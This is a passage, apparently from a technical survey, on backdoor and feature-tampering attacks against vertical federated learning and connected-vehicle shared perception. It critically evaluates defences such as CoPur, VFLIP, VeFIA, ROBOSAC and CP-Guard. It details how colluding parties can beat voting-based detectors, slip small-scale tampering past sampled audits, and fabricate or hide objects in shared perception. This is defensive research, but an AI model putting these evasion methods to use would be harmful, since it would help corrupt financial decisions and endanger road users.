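*RIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested CoPur against lies of this kind using LR-BA, an attack in which the attacker trains a small model to infer labels from its own embeddings. The attacker averages the embeddings that this model confidently assigns to the target label, then adjusts the average so that the model predicts the target more strongly. The attack doesn't need the fusion model or the training labels, but it does need some outside data.

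The tests covered three image datasets and two financial datasets, with one attacker among four parties or several among eight. CoPur was vulnerable to LR-BA in most tests. Cho and colleagues explain that the attacker can find an embedding that is typical of the target label and lies within the plausible set. They never calculated a gradient through the purifier, so a fully adaptive attack might do even better.

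A block that is typical of "lend" can still contradict the bank's block, and CoPur should detect this if the parties' data overlap enough. Its failure suggests that in these systems the other parties' data didn't contradict the false block strongly enough. That is plausible for images cut into pieces, since many left halves could go with the same right half.

Dhasade and colleagues tested CoPur with 17 parties that each saw the whole input and sent a score for every label, so the parties' data overlapped far more than in vertical federated learning. Without an attack, CoPur classified 73.0% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, slightly more than the 70.5% for the researchers' own defence. But its accuracy fell almost to the level of random guessing when one party flipped its scores and the factor it multiplied them by rose from 1 to 16. Accuracy fell just as low when the number of dishonest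 parties rose from one to four.

This is hard to reconcile with the original results, in which CoPur still worked with three flipping parties out of ten and a multiplier of up to 20. It also seems to conflict with the theorem, in which the size of a lie doesn't matter. Dhasade and colleagues attribute the failure to CoPur's use of raw scores, which can take any value, whereas their own defence uses probabilities. That explains how a party can send a huge lie, but not why purification fails to remove it.

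One possibility is that the autoencoder didn't reproduce the honest scores well enough. The parties had trained on different mixtures of labels, so they may have disagreed in ways that are hard to compress. Another is that the search stopped too early. The slope of a distance doesn't get steeper as the distance grows, so if the search begins at the received vector, undoing a corruption ten times as large may take about ten times as many steps. The researchers allowed 10 to 40 optimisation steps, depending on the dataset.

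Dhasade and colleagues also designed an attack in which the liars support the strongest wrong label. In one version, each liar supports the label its own scores rank second. In the other, they all support the server's second choice, so they push towards the same label. CoPur lost a lot of accuracy under this attack on CIFAR-10 and on news articles, but held up better on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels. The researchers suggest that more labels make the lies sparser. This is doubtful, because CoPur relies on few parties lying, and the number of liars doesn't depend on the number of labels. Projection did even worse than CoPur.

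Both groups were presenting their own defences, so they had little reason to tune CoPur as carefully as its designers would. Still, both found that CoPur's performance on the two original datasets doesn't carry over to every system.

### Clean training and seconds per case

CoPur must be trained on embeddings that the server knows are honest, because its autoencoder learns to accept its training data as plausible. If a dishonest party tampers with enough training cases, purification won't correct similar false embeddings later. Liu and colleagues consider clean training realistic when the sensors belong to the operator, but it is much less realistic when one party is a finance company that may be dishonest from the start. Their earlier method, *RVFR*, is designed to learn the plausible vectors from partly poisoned data, but only if the poisoned share is small.

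The autoencoder can also go out of date. The sensor-data autoencoder was trained on about 29 hours of one person's recordings. If that person gets a new job or starts carrying the phone in a different pocket, honest combinations of readings may no longer fit the patterns in those recordings. When a party retrains its local model, the numbers in its block change meaning, and the server must retrain both the autoencoder and the fusion model. In the experiments, the whole training process took less than an hour for the sensors and a couple of hours for the photographs.

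Prediction is slow as well. The *Supplemental Material for CoPur* gives a testing time of a few seconds per case, because the server solves a new optimisation problem each time. That is fast enough for a bank deciding on a loan or a phone that sends one set of readings a minute, but too slow for a website choosing an advertisement while a page loads. At three seconds each, the 10,000 photographs in the untargeted test would take more than eight hours on a single graphics card. A server could save time by purifying only the cases with unusually high reconstruction error, but corrupted embeddings plausible enough to keep that error low would then reach the fusion model unchanged.

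## Detecting corrupted contributions and auditing the parties

CoPur repairs the combined vector without identifying which party lied. A bank would want to know, because it could then stop paying the finance company, reclaim its fees or look for another supplier. To find out, the bank can look for evidence in the embeddings or check the computation that produced them.

### Checks on size

The simplest check compares the length of each block (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) with that party's usual range. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) considers the equivalent check in horizontal federated learning, where the server ignores any model update longer than some limit M. An attacker who knows M can always stay just within it. The paper therefore treats the check as equivalent to shrinking long updates:

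update / max(1, ‖update‖/M)

If M is 2, an update of length 10 shrinks to length 2, and an update of length 1.5 stays as it is.

Suppose the watch's honest blocks have lengths between 4 and 6, and the server rejects any block longer than 7. The server would catch a party that reverses its block and multiplies it by ten, but would miss one that reverses its block without enlarging it much or replays a genuine block from another day.

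Size checks are also less useful against coalitions. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) tests an attacker who sends an enlarged version of an embedding typical of the target label, adding random noise so that repeated attacks don't look identical. With four parties supplying features, the attack succeeds about 94% of the time on handwritten digits and 85% on CIFAR-10. It succeeds less often if the embedding is too large, which the paper attributes partly to a higher risk of detection. The attacker enlarges the embedding only to outweigh the honest parties. A coalition has fewer honest parties to outweigh, so it can send embeddings closer to normal size.

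### Predicting each block from the others

A false block of normal size may still conflict with the other blocks. *VFLIP* describes a defence that looks for such conflicts between pairs of parties. It works in four steps:

1. After joint training, the server takes the embeddings from the last round and trains an autoencoder to fill in missing blocks. In some exercises it predicts one block from all the others, and in some from just one other.
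2. At prediction time, the server predicts each party's block from each other party's block separately. The score is the distance between the prediction and the block that arrived.
3. If the score is above a threshold, it counts as one vote against the party whose block the server was predicting.
4. If the votes against a party exceed half the number of parties, the server removes its block. The autoencoder then reconstructs all the blocks from the remaining ones.

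In symbols, the score for party i's block, as predicted from party j's, is

s_{j→i} = ‖ĥ_{j→i} − h_i‖

where ĥ_{j→i} is the prediction. The threshold is

t_i = μ_i + ρσ_i

where μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of party i's scores on the training data. The researchers set ρ to 2 on four datasets and 2.5 on the fifth. If the watch's scores average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, a score above 1.6 counts as a vote against it.

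Each party has a single threshold, although some parties are much better than others at predicting its block. Suppose three sensors usually predict the watch's block with an error of 1 and a fourth with an error of 5. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation about 1.7, so the threshold is about 5.5. A false block could then differ from the three good predictions by five times their usual error without any sensor voting against it. Setting a separate threshold for each pair of sensors would avoid this.

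The voting rule is also stricter than it looks, because a party can't vote on itself. With four parties, the server removes a block only if all three other blocks count against it. With two parties, the server can never remove a block, because removal takes more than one vote and each block can receive only one.

### Tests of VFLIP and RIP

The tests of VFLIP use two backdoor attacks, VILLAIN and BadVFL. (Naseri and colleagues use the name BadVFL for a different attack.) The table gives the attack success rates against VFLIP when the attackers know the training labels. Without a defence, all of these attacks succeed at least 92% of the time.

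| Dataset | BadVFL, one attacker of four | VILLAIN, one of four | BadVFL, three of eight | VILLAIN, three of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6% | 3% | 8% | 6% |
| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 5% | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| Imagenette (larger photographs) | 4% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| NUS-WIDE | 12% | 6% | 14% | 8% |
| Bank Marketing | 13% | 9% | 18% | 17% |

The defence lowers ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 to 3 points with four parties and 2.5 to 4 points with eight. It does worst on the bank data, which most resembles the loan example.

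The test involves a real coalition, since the three attackers share what they know and insert their triggers at the same time. It is demanding because removing a block in a system of eight parties takes five votes, and only five parties are honest. Some of the protection probably comes from the last step, which reconstructs every block even when the server has removed none. Reconstruction is also the paper's explanation for the good results against small triggers.

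Even without a defence, attackers are weaker when they have to infer the labels. Under this condition, BadVFL succeeds only 31% of the time on CIFAR-10 without a defence and 14% with VFLIP. How realistic these tests are depends on the label inference method, which comes from VILLAIN. The paper reports that the method was 89% accurate on CIFAR-10, but He and Chang, using a different setup, found that only 9% to 16% of the cases it selected had the target label.

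The researchers also designed an attack on the detector. In the last round of training, the attackers added the trigger to some cases with other labels, so that the autoencoder would learn to treat those combinations as normal. This slightly raised the attack's success rate against VFLIP but also weakened the link between the trigger and the target label. The test doesn't cover attackers who behave honestly in training and then search for a block that fools both the detector and the fusion model.

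Cho and colleagues developed RIP from VFLIP and applied the method to attackers who don't interfere with training. The server predicts one party's block from the others and uses the prediction error as the score. If the error marks a block as malicious, the server replaces it with the autoencoder's output. The paper follows VFLIP here and doesn't specify its own threshold. The researchers tested RIP and CoPur against feature flipping and the targeted attack LR-BA, with one or several attackers.

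Cho and colleagues report that RIP resisted all these attacks, including LR-BA, which usually defeated CoPur. Against a single attacker, RIP raised robust accuracy by an average factor of 18. A few cases that start with almost no accuracy can inflate such an average. Going from 0.5% to 70% is a factor of 140, while going from 35% to 70% is a factor of two.

LR-BA also does not account for the detector. Tan and colleagues found in 2025 that some targeted attacks still succeed against servers with anomaly detectors.

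### When the liars are in the majority

Cho and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the parties are dishonest. An example with five sensors shows why. The sensors are the phone's accelerometer, gyroscope and magnetometer, the watch's accelerometer, and location. While the owner sits still, an adversary who controls the three phone sensors replays their blocks from one moment of a real walk.

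The three false blocks come from the same moment, so they fit one another perfectly, but they conflict with the two honest blocks. Suppose that whenever two blocks conflict, each gets a vote against it. With five parties, VFLIP removes any block that gets at least three votes.

| Attack | Votes against each liar | Votes against each honest party | Blocks the server removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One liar | 4 | 1 | The liar's |
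| Two liars who agree | 3 | 2 | Both liars' |
| Three liars who disagree | 4 | 3 | All five |
| Three liars who agree | 2 | 3 | Both honest parties' |

In the last row, the server removes the watch's and the location's blocks and reconstructs them from the phone's false ones, so all five blocks describe a walk. Without the defence, the fusion model would have received two uncorrupted blocks, so the defence has made the attack stronger. If the server's operator also penalises flagged parties, it will penalise the honest ones.

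In the third row, the same three sensors replay three unrelated activities instead of coordinating. Each false block conflicts with all four other blocks, and only the two honest blocks agree. The votes count against all five parties, so the server can't tell who is honest, but it can detect that something is wrong and refuse to make a prediction. When the false blocks agree, the votes give a clear but wrong answer about who is honest. Any check that treats agreement as evidence of honesty has this weakness, including consensus checks among vehicles that share what their sensors detect.

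A coalition can escape detection without a majority. Suppose the adversary controls only the accelerometer and gyroscope, and replays data from when the owner was pacing around the room while the owner is actually sitting. The magnetometer and the watch conflict with the false blocks, but the location doesn't, because it is the same for both activities. Each false block therefore gets two votes against it, and the server removes nothing because removal requires three. This agrees with the d/2 limit, because only four blocks differ between the two activities and the coalition controls two of them.

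Coalitions that split a trigger have a further advantage, since each member changes its block less and so gets lower scores.

### Testing the parties on cases with known labels

A server that has the correct labels for some cases doesn't have to rely on a majority. Yang, Fan and colleagues apply this idea to graph data in *A Robust Detection and Correction Framework for GNN-based Vertical Federated Learning*. Between training and deployment, their server requests embeddings of these labeled cases from every party and measures how much each party contributes to correct predictions.

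The measure is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory. The server considers every order in which it could add the parties' blocks and averages the effect of adding a given party's block. For party i, it calculates

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · ( F(S and i) − F(S) )

Here S runs over all groups of the other parties, |S| is the number of parties in the group, and F is 1 if the server predicts the correct label from the given blocks and 0 if it doesn't.

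Suppose two parties are honest and a third is lying. The server is right with either honest block alone, both honest blocks, or all three. It is wrong with no blocks, the false block alone, or the false block and one honest block. The contributions come to 2/3 for each honest party and −1/3 for the liar.

Yang and colleagues add up each party's contributions over all the known cases and flag the party with the lowest total. During later predictions, the server finds the training case in which the other parties' blocks are most similar to the current ones, and replaces the flagged party's block with its block from that case.

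This defence, RDC-GVFL, was tested on three citation networks with two to four parties, one of them dishonest. The attacker added random noise to its block, sent nothing, flipped its features or used Graph-Fraudster, which alters the links in the attacker's part of the network. The server identified the dishonest party every time in most settings, and 78% of the time in the worst. In a two-party test on one network, feature flipping reduced accuracy from 80% to 20.5%, and the defence raised it to 71%. Discarding the false block without replacing it raised accuracy to only 53%.

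The server uses no threshold, so it flags a party even when every party is honest. In that case, the defence lowers accuracy from 80% to 71% on the same network. The server is most likely to wrongly flag an honest party whose data is less useful than the others'. If two parties are lying, the server catches at most one of them.

Liars can't make honest parties look bad just by agreeing with one another. If three liars push a case with a known label towards the wrong one, their contributions fall and the honest parties' contributions rise.

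The larger problem is that the method assumes the attacker doesn't know about the test. A finance company that recognises the test can send uncorrupted embeddings until the test ends. The bank could hide the test by mixing old customers with known outcomes into its daily requests. That would expose a company that falsifies many embeddings at random, but not one that falsifies only those of a few chosen customers.

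### Auditing the computation

VeFIT, the attack by Huang and colleagues, is hard to detect from the embeddings alone because it keeps false embeddings close to honest ones. The finance company would follow the rules during training, then tamper with both its records and its local model. It prepares the changes in advance, using labels it has inferred for some training cases, and applies the same changes to every case it attacks. On a credit card fraud dataset, tampering with every case lowers accuracy from 98% to 49%, about the same as random guessing.

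Huang and colleagues tested three detectors, including VFLIP, on a mixture of half honest and half tampered cases. On average, the detectors caught only 29% of the tampered cases. About 53% of the cases they flagged were tampered, barely above the 50% expected from flagging at random. The test put VFLIP at a disadvantage because it relies on comparing several parties, and the system had only two. VFLIP's published voting rule can't flag anyone in a two-party system, so Huang and colleagues presumably adapted it.

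They propose an audit called VeFIA instead. The bank checks whether the finance company ran the agreed model on its stored data, without seeing the data. This requires a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area inside a processor. The owner of the machine can't read or change what happens there, and the bank can verify remotely which program is running. The finance company installs this hardware, and the audit proceeds as follows:

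1. Before the two firms match their records, the protected program computes a hash of the finance company's data. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone edits the data.
2. After training, the bank tests the company's local model on cases that it selects secretly. If the accuracy is good enough, the protected program stores a hash of the model as well.
3. For each batch of customers, the company computes all the embeddings on its ordinary hardware. At the same time, the bank secretly sends the protected program a random selection of the customers.
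4. The protected program checks the data and the model against their hashes and recomputes the selected embeddings. The bank compares the results with what the company sent.

The protected area is slow, so it runs only the first layers of the local model. A coordinator, an outside firm that also joins the parties' embeddings, runs the remaining layers. Since the coordinator might try to reconstruct the raw data from what it receives, the system learns during training to add a disturbance that hides private details. In tests with four reconstruction attacks, the disturbance made the reconstructed data 73% less similar to the originals on average and lowered the joint model's accuracy by about half a point.

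### How much tampering an audit catches

Let N be the number of cases in a batch, K the fraction the company tampers with and W the fraction the bank checks. The probability that the bank checks at least one tampered case is

1 − C(N − KN, WN) / C(N, WN)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b cases from a. For example, if the company tampers with two of ten cases and the bank checks three, there are 120 possible selections and 56 of them miss both tampered cases. The bank catches the company 53% of the time.

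Huang and colleagues choose W so that the protected program finishes checking its selected cases at the same time as the ordinary hardware finishes the whole batch. The audit therefore adds no delay, and in the tests the two running times differed by 0.56% on average. The bank can check far fewer cases when the local models process images, because these models take much longer to run in the protected system. The last column of the table gives the fraction of a batch that the company must tamper with for its chance of being caught, as calculated by the formula, to reach 99.99%.

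| Dataset | Cases in a batch | Share checked | Cases checked (approx.) | Tampering needed for 99.99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 21,969 | 34.4% | 7,560 | 0.11% |
| Credit card fraud | 170,589 | 39.6% | 67,550 | 0.011% |
| Medical images | 17,687 | 0.42% | 74 | 11.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15,000 | 0.35% | 53 | 16.2% |

The paper's headline claim is that VeFIA detects tampering with 99.99% probability once it affects more than 5.4% of cases. The 5.4% threshold is an average of four measured values that range from 0.01% to 11%, so it describes none of the datasets well. The measured thresholds are also lower than those the formula gives, although the formula is exact for random sampling. On CIFAR-10, the measured threshold is 11.2%, but the formula gives a detection probability of 99.8% at that level. The experiments probably had too few runs to distinguish 99.8% from 99.99%.

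These figures concern large-scale tampering. If the company falsifies a single customer's embedding, the bank catches it only if that customer is in the sample, which has a probability of 34% at the Bank Marketing rate and 0.35% at the CIFAR-10 rate. With ten false embeddings in a batch, the probability of catching at least one rises to 98.5% at the Bank Marketing rate, but only to about 3.5% at the CIFAR-10 rate. A company that wants one loan approved may therefore accept the risk, especially if the system uses large local models.

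When the bank does check a tampered case, it can be almost certain of the result. In Huang and colleagues' tests, VeFIA flagged every tampered case in its samples. It flagged no honest ones, although ordinary and protected hardware can round numbers slightly differently, which could cause false alarms.

An audit also handles coalitions better than a comparison of embeddings does. It checks each party against that party's own data and model, so colluding parties gain nothing by making their false embeddings agree. A larger coalition can be easier to catch. If three parties falsify their blocks for the same customer, and the bank draws a separate 34.4% sample for each party, it catches at least one of them 72% of the time. Every party needs its own protected hardware, but the audits can run in parallel. In tests with three to nine data parties, they took about 5% longer on average than with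 one.

### What an audit can't catch

VeFIA flags a party for tampering but does not find every case the party tampered with. The bank can stop the collaboration and reclaim its fees, but it would have to investigate further to find out which past decisions were wrong.

The coordinator must also run its part of the model honestly. If it colludes with the finance company, the two might falsify the result the bank uses for comparison. Huang and colleagues suggest having several independent coordinators repeat the computation, so that a single honest one would reveal a mismatch, but they haven't built such a system. They also leave out side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from protected hardware by observing things such as its power use.

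The threat model also assumes honest training. The bank approves a local model if it is accurate, but a model with a backdoor can be accurate too. The hash then guarantees only that the company keeps using the approved model.

The most basic gap is that the hash can't reveal raw data that was false from the start. If the finance company invents a customer's record before the protected program computes the hash, the record will pass every later check against it. Huang and colleagues argue that the company doesn't yet know which records will be used for training, and that bad training data would lower the model's accuracy and deter the bank. That is a reasonable argument against falsifying thousands of records, but a handful of invented records among 20,000 would hardly affect accuracy.

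A hash also can't verify records created after it was made. A lender could hash its new records every day, but it could falsify them first. The ten sensors have the same problem, since they produce new readings every minute. Protected hardware inside the phone could confirm that the agreed model processed the microphone's signal, but if somebody plays a recording next to the phone, the model will correctly compute an embedding of a false sound.

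## Attacks on perception shared between vehicles

Connected cars can exchange sensor data so that each one detects things its own sensors can't, such as a cyclist behind a parked lorry. Researchers call this collaborative perception. Each car fuses the data it receives with its own, without a central server, so it can compare other cars' contributions with what it detects itself.

### From feature maps to objects

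Most studies use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. *CP-Guard+* (2025) sets out the process in four steps:

1. Each car turns its readings into a feature map, a grid in which every cell holds numbers that describe one patch of ground.
2. The other cars send their maps to the receiver, shifted and rotated to match its position.
3. The receiver fuses these maps with its own.
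4. A decoder turns the fused map into a set of boxes, each marking an object such as a car or a pedestrian.

A feature map is an embedding arranged in space, and each car's map is one block of the receiver's input.

The receiver can usually trust its own map, whereas the server with ten sensors had no block it could trust. A bank that runs its own fusion server can trust its own block, but its records may overlap too little with the finance company's to show that the company's block is corrupted.

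Feature maps from different cars overlap much more than embeddings from different kinds of sensors. If all the cars use the same encoder, a given cell describes the same patch of road in every map once the receiver has aligned them. Taking the median of each cell across the maps therefore makes sense, whereas taking the median of embeddings from a watch and a microphone doesn't.

Attacks also differ in how they affect the output. An attacker can cause errors throughout the scene, or add or hide one car and leave everything else correct.

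Attackers probably also know more about the model here than in the finance company example. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2024) point out in *CP-Guard* that every car carries a copy of the model, so anyone who controls a car can inspect it. This makes full knowledge of the model a more realistic assumption.

### Causing as many errors as possible

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, studied an attacker that wants the receiver to miss real objects and detect false ones, regardless of which objects are affected. The attacker uses gradient descent to alter its feature map, and may change each number by at most 0.1.

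The researchers measured the damage by average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the system misses real objects or detects false ones. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the real object's box is more than 70% of the total area the two boxes cover.

The attack does less damage when more honest cars take part, because each one dilutes the false map. With only two cars, the attacker and the receiver, the attack lowers average precision from 82 to 8. With four cars it falls from 90 to 52, and with six from 93 to 76.

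Tu and colleagues also tested coalitions with and without coordination, a comparison that most experiments on vertical federated learning lack. The table gives average precision under attack, and the totals include the receiver.

| Corrupted cars | Four cars | Five cars | Six cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 52.3 | 65.0 | 76.2 |
| Two, acting separately | 39.0 | 52.0 | 64.0 |
| Two, coordinated | 28.3 | 41.3 | 54.5 |
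| Three, acting separately | 24.3 | 38.2 | 51.6 |
| Three, coordinated | 12.1 | 22.8 | 35.1 |

Coordination lowers average precision by a further 9.5 to 16.5 points. Two coordinated attackers do nearly as much damage as three who act separately. Attackers who act separately each assume that all the other maps are unaltered, so their changes can interfere with one another, as in the product example.

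Replacing the mean with a median inside the fusion model raises average precision under attack from 52 to 68 with four cars and one attacker, but lowers it from 90 to 87 when there is no attack. If only one of four cars can see a pedestrian, the median is likely to discard that car's evidence.

Adversarial training works much better than it did in *CoPur*, probably because the changes are so small. A model trained against three coordinated attackers scores at least 88.5 against zero to three attackers. A model trained against one attacker scores 90 against one but only 75 against three, so the operator needs to anticipate how many attackers will coordinate.

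### Adding or hiding one object

An attack that fills the scene with errors is easy to notice. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) reproduced Tu's attack in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, and it added an average of 56 false objects per frame, many of them off the road. Their own attacks add or hide one object at a chosen place.

The attacker has to work in real time. It can't know what the receiver's sensors are about to record, so it prepares each change from the previous frame, about a tenth of a second earlier. It alters only the part of its own feature map around the chosen place.

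The researchers tested adding a false car and hiding a real one, each in 300 simulated scenes with three to five cars, one of them corrupted. When the cars shared feature maps, the attacker added a false car in 90% of the scenes and hid a real one in 99.3%. The test for a false car was lenient, since any overlap between a detected box and the chosen place counted as success. When the cars shared raw readings, the success rates were 86% for adding a car and 87% for hiding one.

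They also tried the attack on recordings from three real cars at a test site. In one scene, a false obstacle appeared in front of a turning car in 92% of frames.

A second attacker raised the success rates by only about two percentage points with feature maps and five with raw readings. One attacker was already close to 100% in some tests, so a second could add little. The attacker also had far more freedom than Tu's attacker, because it only had to keep each number within its normal range. The small gain fits the earlier finding that coordination matters most when no party can succeed alone.

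Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called CAD, in which each car also shares a simple map that marks areas as free, occupied or unknown. The receiver looks for places that one car marks as free and another as occupied. It then checks the detected objects against the combined map and raises an alarm if an object appears in an area marked as free.

An attacker can falsify its own simple map to match its false data, but the honest cars' maps will still conflict with it. The paper's abstract gives CAD's detection rate as 91.5%, but in the detailed results the rates for the four new attacks range from 81% to 84%. Adding a second attacker lowers the detection rate by about five percentage points.

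The study also gives a rough measure of what a trusted block is worth. Attackers could try to make the other cars' maps useless by contradicting them everywhere. Using only its own map, the receiver would still detect 70% of false objects, compared with 80% with everyone's maps. For missing objects, the rate falls from 43% to 29%. (These rates include ordinary detection mistakes as well as attacks.)

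### Finding a subset that agrees

Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, use the receiver's own view to choose which cars to trust. Their method, ROBOSAC, works as follows:

1. The receiver detects objects from its own map alone.
2. It picks a random subset of the other cars, fuses their maps with its own and detects objects again.
3. If the two results are similar enough, it keeps the second one.
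4. If they aren't, it tries another subset. When it runs out of attempts, it uses its own result.

Unlike a certified vote over subsets, this method doesn't guarantee that the accepted subset is honest, but it also doesn't need an honest majority. In principle, the receiver can find one honest car among five by comparing each with its own view.

Suppose that two of five collaborators are corrupt and the receiver wants a subset of three. There are ten such subsets, and only one contains no corrupt car. If every draw is independent, the chance of finding it within N draws is

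1 − 0.9^N

The chance of drawing at least one clean subset reaches 99% at 44 draws. Li and colleagues calculate that 19 draws are enough, because they give each car in a subset an independent 60% chance of being honest. But once the receiver has picked one honest car, only two of the remaining four are honest. A subset is therefore clean 10% of the time, not 0.6³ = 21.6%. With 19 draws, the correct chance of success is about 86%, which matches their experimental result.

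The receiver does not need to draw the same subset twice. Trying all ten in random order is certain to reach the clean one, after 5.5 attempts on average. The experiment took 10.4 attempts on average and 39 in the worst case.

The receiver could also test the five cars one at a time. According to the paper's timings, detection takes 17 milliseconds from the receiver's own map and 27 for each fusion. Five separate tests and a final fusion of the cars that pass would take about 180 milliseconds, just within the 200 milliseconds between frames in the dataset. Testing all ten subsets could take 287 milliseconds. Li and colleagues rule out individual tests because they don't scale to large groups, but five cars is a small group. A coalition could perhaps design maps that do harm only when combined. The final fusion might reveal the harm, but not which cars caused it.

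ROBOSAC worked well against attacks that cause errors all over the scene. With one attacker among five collaborators, it raised average precision from 40 to 77, in a test that required only 50% overlap. The receiver scored 64 using only its own map, so with ROBOSAC it kept most of the benefit of collaborating. ROBOSAC also worked when the attack method changed, whereas the same change reduced an adversarially trained model's score from 76 to 43.

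Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attack with a small effect on the output might get past their check. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, use a measure of similarity that shows why:

similarity = matched objects / (objects in A + objects in B − matched objects)

where A and B are the two sets of detected objects. If the receiver detects ten cars and an attacker adds one, the similarity is 10/11, or 0.91. Two honest results from consecutive frames score only about 0.8 on average.

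*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) reports tests of ROBOSAC against one to three false objects inserted through feature maps. ROBOSAC's detection rate was 1% to 3%, about the same as its false alarm rate. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack that shifts the apparent positions of objects over a series of frames to provoke dangerous driving. The paper proposes checking individual objects, which detects small local changes better.

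### Testing groups of cars

ROBOSAC requires the number of corrupt cars or an estimate of it. CP-Guard avoids this requirement by splitting the collaborators into two groups and fusing each group's maps with the receiver's own. The receiver accepts the whole group if the fused result agrees with its own result, and splits the group again if it doesn't.

With five collaborators, two of them corrupt, splitting the cars into groups takes 6.6 tests on average and never more than eight. Hu and colleagues present this as an improvement on ROBOSAC's average of 10.4, but testing the cars individually would take only five. Splitting should save time when there are many cars and few attackers, because one test can then clear a large group.

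The experiments label each patch of ground as road, building, vehicle and so on, and score the overlap with the correct labels from 0 to 100. The score is 40.5 when no car is malicious and 14.3 under the strongest attack without a defence. CP-Guard raises the score under that attack to 39.3, about two points above the 37.1 that a car achieves using only its own data. Against another attack, CP-Guard's advantage over not collaborating is less than one point.

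Any car with a trustworthy view of its own can rely on that view alone. A defence for shared perception has to outperform both this option and an undefended system.

### Tests with several colluding cars

Some recent studies still assume a single attacker. In *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026), the attacker controls one car or its communication link, and the cars use different encoders. In *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026), one malicious car uses records of earlier exchanges to choose when and where a false object will be most believable.

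Other work considers coalitions of attackers. *Malicious Agent Detection for Robust Multi-Agent Collaborative Perception* (2023) covers both independent attackers and one attacker who controls several cars. *GCP* (2025) and *CP-uniGuard* (2025) both assume a set of malicious cars, and *CP-uniGuard* also assumes that the adversary has full knowledge of the model. According to *GLST* (2026), defences that rely on one kind of evidence may fail when several attackers cooperate to make their maps statistically similar to those from honest cars.

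Yu and colleagues test the largest coalitions relative to group size, with up to four of five cars corrupted. The receiver's own map can also be false, since an attacker might fool its LiDAR with a laser. Their defence, PRBI, therefore compares each result with the previous frame instead of the receiver's own view.

In each frame, the receiver divides all five cars into two groups and tests both. It estimates the number of attackers from the share of tests that pass. If the grouping is random, each attacker is absent from a given group half the time, so two attackers are both absent a quarter of the time. A pass rate of 25% therefore suggests two attackers. The receiver also records which cars pass, and in later frames it groups the most suspicious cars together.

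With two of five cars corrupted, average precision under three types of attack was between 11 and 17 without a defence and between 69 and 72 with the PRBI defence. An honest car working alone scored 56. In the main tests, PRBI identified every corrupted car, usually within about four frames, but it also wrongly flagged some honest cars when two were corrupted.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The first frame has to be correct, and PRBI treats the cars that have never passed a test as the attackers. A corrupted car could evade this rule by sending uncorrupted maps in a few frames, or by adding a single false object, because the result would still resemble the previous frame. When Li and colleagues had earlier tried comparing with the previous frame to save time, ROBOSAC's success rate fell from 98% to 85%.

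PRBI takes longer to settle in larger groups, needing about 100 frames with 15 cars and up to 500 with 20. At five frames a second, that is 20 to 100 seconds, and cars at a junction may not stay together that long.

### Objects the receiver can't see

Collaborators that see what the receiver can't are the most useful, but their maps also change its results the most. Suppose the receiver detects four cars, and an honest car across the junction reveals six more behind a lorry. The results with and without the honest car's map have four of ten cars in common, a similarity of 0.4. If an attacker adds one false car instead, the results have four of five in common, a similarity of 0.8. A check based on overall agreement would therefore give the attacker a higher score than the honest car.

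CP-Guard becomes less accurate when it is too strict. Its agreement score can't exceed 0.5, and Hu and colleagues got the best accuracy when they rejected groups that scored below 0.08. Raising this threshold to 0.15 lowered accuracy from 39.3 to 37.5, close to the 37.1 of a car that uses no data from others. The researchers attribute this drop to the receiver rejecting honest cars. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 let the attacker through, and accuracy fell to 26.0.

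A trusted block helps only with what the receiver can see. If a car's presence would change the receiver's own map, the receiver can tell whether the car is there, however many other vehicles lie. If the car would be hidden behind a lorry, the receiver's map would be the same either way, so the d/2 limit applies to the other vehicles. If three of them can see the place, the receiver can tolerate one liar. If only one can see it, the receiver has to either trust that vehicle or ignore it.

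CAD handles differences between what honest cars see better than a check on overall agreement. If the receiver marks an area as unknown, another car's report about that area doesn't count as a conflict, so an honest car can add objects hidden from the receiver without looking suspicious. But CAD can't detect a false report about an area that no honest car sees. In the simulated scenes, honest cars together saw 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the receiver and 95.6% within 30 metres. Roads with fewer connected cars would presumably have more unseen areas.

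When two cars send conflicting reports about an area the receiver can't see, the receiver could treat any reported object as real. Zhang and colleagues' results for cars that share finished bounding boxes show the effect of this rule. Attempts to hide a real object succeeded only 0.3% of the time, because one accurate report was enough to reveal it, but attempts to add a false one succeeded 98.7% of the time. The rule would prevent some collisions, but an attacker controlling one car could make others brake at will.
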